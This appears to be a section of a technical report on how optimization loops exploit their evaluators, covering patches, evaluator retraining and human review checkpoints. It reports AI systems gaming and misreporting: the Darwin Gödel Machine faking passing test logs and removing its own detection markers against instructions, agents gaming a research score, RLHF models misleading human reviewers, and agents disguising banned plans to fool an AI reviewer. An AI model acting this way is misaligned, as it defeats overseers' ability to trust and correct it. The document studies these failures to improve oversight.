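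Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the software added a written rule against it to the prompt. Plans that broke any of these rules earned nothing. One airline plan recommended buying a cheaper ticket with a connection, getting off at the layover, and carrying only hand luggage so that no bag would continue to the final destination.

The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. A model that received the growing list of patches but no training found 43%. Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the systems.

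| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 |
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 |

The model found loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five systems, so the patches reduced how much the loopholes were worth. But later plans often reused the same underlying exploit in wording that complied with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned a visible way of scoring points but left the mechanism behind it intact.

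The institutions were simulated, and a language model decided which plans counted as known loopholes, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. The patches were also written in ordinary language, which leaves room for interpretation.

A patch in code can be more reliable if it checks the requirement itself. In the transaction-scheduling task, a rule against scheduling only one transaction would have stopped the most extreme program, but not the one that skipped about 45. Counting completed transactions would have stopped both. Poudel and colleagues added a patch of this kind, a size check, to their cache-compression search.

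Learned judges are harder to repair because a change may work only on the cases that prompted it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched them 51.9% of the time, which implies only about 41% on the 39 repositories the developers had not used. A repaired evaluator therefore needs to be tested on cases that were not used to repair it.

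### Retraining on the latest candidates

Retraining is meant to correct the evaluator for a region of new candidates instead of one exploit at a time. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated RLHF runs, retraining reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activations to track how its outputs change. This addresses the weakness of a fixed reward model, but scoring the new outputs correctly also requires reliable information about which of them are good.

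Plant breeders have measured how a predictor's accuracy changes under repeated selection. In genomic selection, they train a model to predict yield from DNA, then breed from the plants with the best predictions without testing them in the field. Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues (2025) did this for three cycles in *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, using a model trained on 419 maize lines. The correlation between predicted and measured yield, corrected for measurement error, was 0.67 before selection and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.49 after the first, second and third cycles. Retraining on field results from earlier cycles raised it to 0.52 for the second cycle and 0.66 for the third. The breeders had selected with the original model, and yield still rose by about 10%, so the model remained useful despite its lower accuracy. The samples had only 28 to 70 lines per cycle and the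 team ran the experiment once, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.49 may be chance. Hamazaki, Tsuda and Iwata (2026) simulated breeding in *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models*. Without retraining, accuracy fell almost to zero by the fourth generation. Retraining at the second generation restored it to about 0.75, after which it declined again.

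*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) replaces evaluators during an evolutionary search. It divides the search into periods, each with one fixed evaluator. The search also evolves rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers. At the end of a period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on this set.

In one experiment, AI agents wrote scientific papers and AI reviewers scored them. A reviewer evolved by a standard search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and was still 80% accurate on the human-labeled set. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the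 papers from a writer evolved against these changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% from one evolved at similar cost against a fixed reviewer.

This is weak evidence that the papers were better. No person reviewed them, and the new reviewer was one of the four panelists. The correction also counted the old reviewer's acceptance of any AI paper as a mistake, even if the paper was good.

The coding results are more reliable because they were measured with held-out software tests. The new method solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the standard search. But the standard search was guided only by tests, while the new method also used an AI code reviewer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from replacing that reviewer during the run and how much came from having one at all.

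### The price of changing evaluators

Scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. If a program scored 70 under a lenient evaluator and its child scores 65 under a stricter one, the child may still be better. Iacob and colleagues delete every score that a replaced evaluator influenced. When they kept the old scores in a control experiment, the rankings before and after a replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator hardly affected the search.

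Rescoring can add many evaluations. In a run of 1,024 evaluations, rescoring everything after each one adds about 524,000 more. If the developer changes evaluators only after evaluations 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, rescoring adds at most 1,023. Iacob and colleagues use this kind of schedule, and avoid further evaluations by rescoring old candidates only when the search returns to them. However, the gaps between changes grow, which gives later candidates more time to adapt to one evaluator.

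Changing evaluators also makes it harder to follow a run's progress. A drop in the score could mean that the candidates got worse or that the new evaluator is stricter, so stopping rules based on the selection score no longer work. The developer needs a held-out evaluator that stays the same throughout the run.

Rotating evaluators or requiring candidates to pass all of them needs only more scoring. Retraining evaluators takes more work because it needs reliable labels for candidates that didn't exist when the run began. The maize breeders needed two seasons of field trials to get such labels.

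A fixed set of labeled examples avoids this expense, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post that it limits the evaluator to what those examples can measure. A reviewer that does well on old human-written papers may misjudge the papers the loop now produces.

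## Human review checkpoints

At a review checkpoint, people look at what the loop has produced and decide whether it should continue. Retraining, by contrast, uses people's judgments to correct the score.

Before the run, the developers need to settle four things:

- how often the loop stops
- what the reviewers inspect
- who may stop the loop for good
- how far the loop goes back if the reviewers find an exploit

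### What to inspect and how far to go back

In a loop that edits programs, if the current winner is too long to read, reviewers can read the edits in its lineage instead. This is often practical because winning lineages tend to be short. A loop that trains weights leaves no edits to read, so reviewers have to sample the model's outputs.

Reviewers also need to inspect the evaluator, because the same exploit will come back if nobody fixes the scoring. They need to check a random sample of losing candidates as well. This can reveal an exploit before a candidate wins by using it, or a good candidate that the evaluator has underrated, like the real C compiler that lost to a lookup table in SpecBench. If 5% of candidates contain an exploit, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

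Returning to the last checkpoint often doesn't remove an exploit. Suppose an exploit enters the winning lineage in generation 14, and the reviewers miss it at generation 20 and catch it at generation 30. The program saved at generation 20 already contains it. The loop has to restart from generation 13, and the developers also have to delete every other descendant of the generation-14 program from the archive. This is possible only if the software has saved every generation. In a loop that updates model weights, that means saving a full copy of the model each round.

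### How long an exploit survives

Suppose reviewers stop the loop every 10 generations and have a 60% chance of catching a given exploit each time. On average, the exploit appears halfway between two reviews, so the loop builds on it for 5 generations before anyone can catch it. The reviewers then miss it 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, times on average, and each miss allows another 10 generations. The total is about 12 generations. With T generations between reviews and a detection rate of p, the average is

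T × (1/p − 1/2)

Reviewing every 5 generations would cut the average time to detect a problem to about 6 generations, and so would raising the detection rate to 90%. But if reviewers have a fixed number of hours, more frequent reviews have to be shorter. If shorter reviews push the detection rate below about 35%, reviewing every 5 generations detects problems later on average than reviewing every 10 with a 60% detection rate.

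Reviewers who miss an exploit at generation 10 will probably miss it again at generation 20, but the formula treats each review as independent. The table shows the share of exploits that remain under three assumptions, each with an average detection rate of 60% at the first review.

| Reviews so far | Every exploit has a 60% chance | Half have a 90% chance, half 30% | Reviewers always see 60% and never see 40% |
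|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 40% |

In the last column, only the first review has any effect. If an exploit appears at a random point in a run of 100 generations, the loop builds on it for about 23 generations on average, and this average grows with the length of the run.

All three columns start at 40%, so a team can't tell from one review which column describes its reviewers. It could find out by planting several kinds of known exploits and recording which ones the same people repeatedly miss. If some kinds always get through, the team needs different reviewers or better tools, because more of the same reviews won't catch them.

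### Faked test logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its language model stays fixed, and an archive keeps every version of the agent that can still edit code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 iterations raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

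Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that when the model's context grew very long, it sometimes wrote a log of a test run with passing results without having run any tests. The false log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The team then used the loop to look for a fix. Their software inserted markers into the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points. The highest possible score was 2. Over 150 iterations, one version reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect imitated tool calls.

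A comment in the new code described the edit as a switch to a structured format, which would look harmless to someone skimming it. Sakana AI says the problem was found quickly because every change in the lineage was recorded. A perfect score after two edits was also a good reason to read them. The checking code was hidden from the agent while it made these edits, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agent could see that code.

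Outsiders caught an earlier exploit in another Sakana AI system, which evolved GPU kernels. In February 2025, the company announced large speedups based on its own tests. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to skip the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem after outside analysts failed to confirm the speedups, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). This is only one case, but it is a reason to include a reviewer from outside the project.

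### Shortcuts that held-out tests missed

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a precursor to its August study of automated researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in seven days of work. The agents closed 97% in five more days, or 800 hours of combined agent time.

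The agents also found several ways to game the score:

- They used patterns in the data. On mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak model altogether.
- They ran the programs that the strong model was supposed to judge, and read off which ones worked.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
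- They worked out some of the hidden test labels from changes in their own scores.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents gamed their environment in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and found new tricks after each attempt to patch it. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours. The team says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The paper concludes that people need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

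The mathematics and coding shortcuts show why reviewers need to read the methods as well as the scores. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had set aside test questions that were harder or came from a different source, but methods that used the shortcuts did well on those too because the same patterns held there. A reviewer therefore couldn't detect the shortcuts from held-out scores, but could see by reading the method that it didn't use the weak model's labels, even though using them was the purpose of the exercise.

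Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. That makes review practical for now, but they expect methods to become harder to verify if loops select only on results. They suggest training the agents to produce work that people can follow.

### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as a run goes on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this with language models of about 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on stand-ins for human approval. For questions about long passages, the stand-in was a reward model trained on human judgments. For programming problems, it was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests.

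Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training signal | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
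|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models barely improved, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, reviewers did worse than chance.

The reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. But its wrong programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote and were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Models trained on correct labels misled people far less often, so the flawed training signal seems responsible, rather than reinforcement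 learning in general.

In the first row, reviewers caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterward. The first figure is about the same as the catch rate in the example with a review every 10 generations. At 35%, the loop in that example would build on an exploit for an average of 24 generations instead of 12.

These models are old, and experts with more time would probably have done better. The result also comes from training on approval, which applies far more pressure than an occasional checkpoint. But something similar happened later with the Gemma model trained on mathematics problems. In most runs, its AI judge accepted more answers after one round, although no more of them were correct.

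Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled by the same errors as the reviewers. A checkpoint should therefore include some cases where someone has independently established the right answer, so the team can measure how often its reviewers are wrong.

### A compiler that accepted invalid programs

Reviewers can also overlook what is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, by their account under continuous human supervision. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need more than nine working weeks to read it all, so its developers had to rely heavily on tests. The compiler passed the entire GCC torture suite, which has more than 900 programs for checking compilers.

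On SpecBench's compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from programs that a compiler should reject. It accepted function calls with too many arguments, variables declared twice in the same scope, and a "break" statement outside any loop. The torture suite checks only whether valid programs produce the right output, so no one had reason to notice these errors from either the suite or the model.

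The gap of 14.5 points was much smaller than the median of 55 for autonomous agents on the same task. But the compiler was a separate project with a different test suite and had never been optimized against SpecBench's visible tests, so the smaller gap doesn't show that supervision helped. Zhao and colleagues blame the structure of the test suite rather than the human oversight. Still, the supervisors could have discovered the fault by compiling one deliberately broken program. Reviewers who work from the specification and ask what the tests leave out are more likely to think of such a program than those who only study the code and its test results.

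### When the verdict decides survival

If a candidate needs the reviewers' approval to survive, the reviewers become another evaluator, and their judgments are reliable only for some candidates. Suppose an exploit has an obvious form, which they always reject, and a disguised form, which they always miss. If the loop retries after each rejection until a candidate passes, any exploit that survives will be disguised.

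A single verdict applies little selection. If reviewers approve half of what they see, each approval adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the ten generations before it can add as much as 12 nats through the ordinary score. But ten verdicts can add as much as 6.9 nats, enough to spread a disguise from one candidate in a thousand to all of them. Written comments make a disguise easier to develop if they go back into the model's prompt, because the model then has a description of what to change.

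Anthropic's August 2026 study gives a small example of review checkpoints, although its reviewers were Claude models rather than people. Each agent wrote a short paper on its proposed method, which the software froze before there were any results. One AI reviewer then checked the code for banned data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The evaluator would not score a method without their approval, and any later edit to the code required a new approval.

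In 8 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues confirmed as cheating, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. One agent planned to copy the format of a sycophancy benchmark and vary the wording enough to defend it as a general pattern. None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard. Agents had a reason to deceive the reviewer because they couldn't get a score without its approval.

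A separate monitor discovered the attempts by reading the agents' full records, including their reasoning, after each run had ended, so its findings couldn't influence that run. Human reviewers can also serve as auditors whose findings don't affect selection. They inspect winners and losers during the run but keep their findings from the loop and from the people adjusting it. Selection then can't favor candidates for fooling the auditors. The auditors can still miss the same errors as the reviewers whose judgments guide selection, just as a held-out test can miss the same errors as an evaluator.

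An audit with no consequences lets an exploit spread. One compromise is to give the auditors only the power to end the run. They would use it once, so the loop couldn't learn from a series of their verdicts. Another is to have one group vote at each checkpoint and a second group audit a random sample of what the first approved. If the auditors find exploits in a growing share of approved candidates, the loop has probably begun to select for whatever the voting group misses. The two groups should not share notes until the run is over.

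### Waiting without inspecting

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This is a pause, which is different from a review. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said the aim was to prevent self-improvement from "accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

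If every model had to wait 14 days before helping to build its successor, there could be at most 26 generations a year, however fast training became. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. At today's pace, a 14-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle by only about 8%.

The 14-day wait doesn't reduce the selection that accumulates in each generation. The time is useful if people spend it looking for problems. If nobody inspects the model, the next generation inherits the same flaws two weeks later. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said this helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

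Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company observes the 14 days. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.
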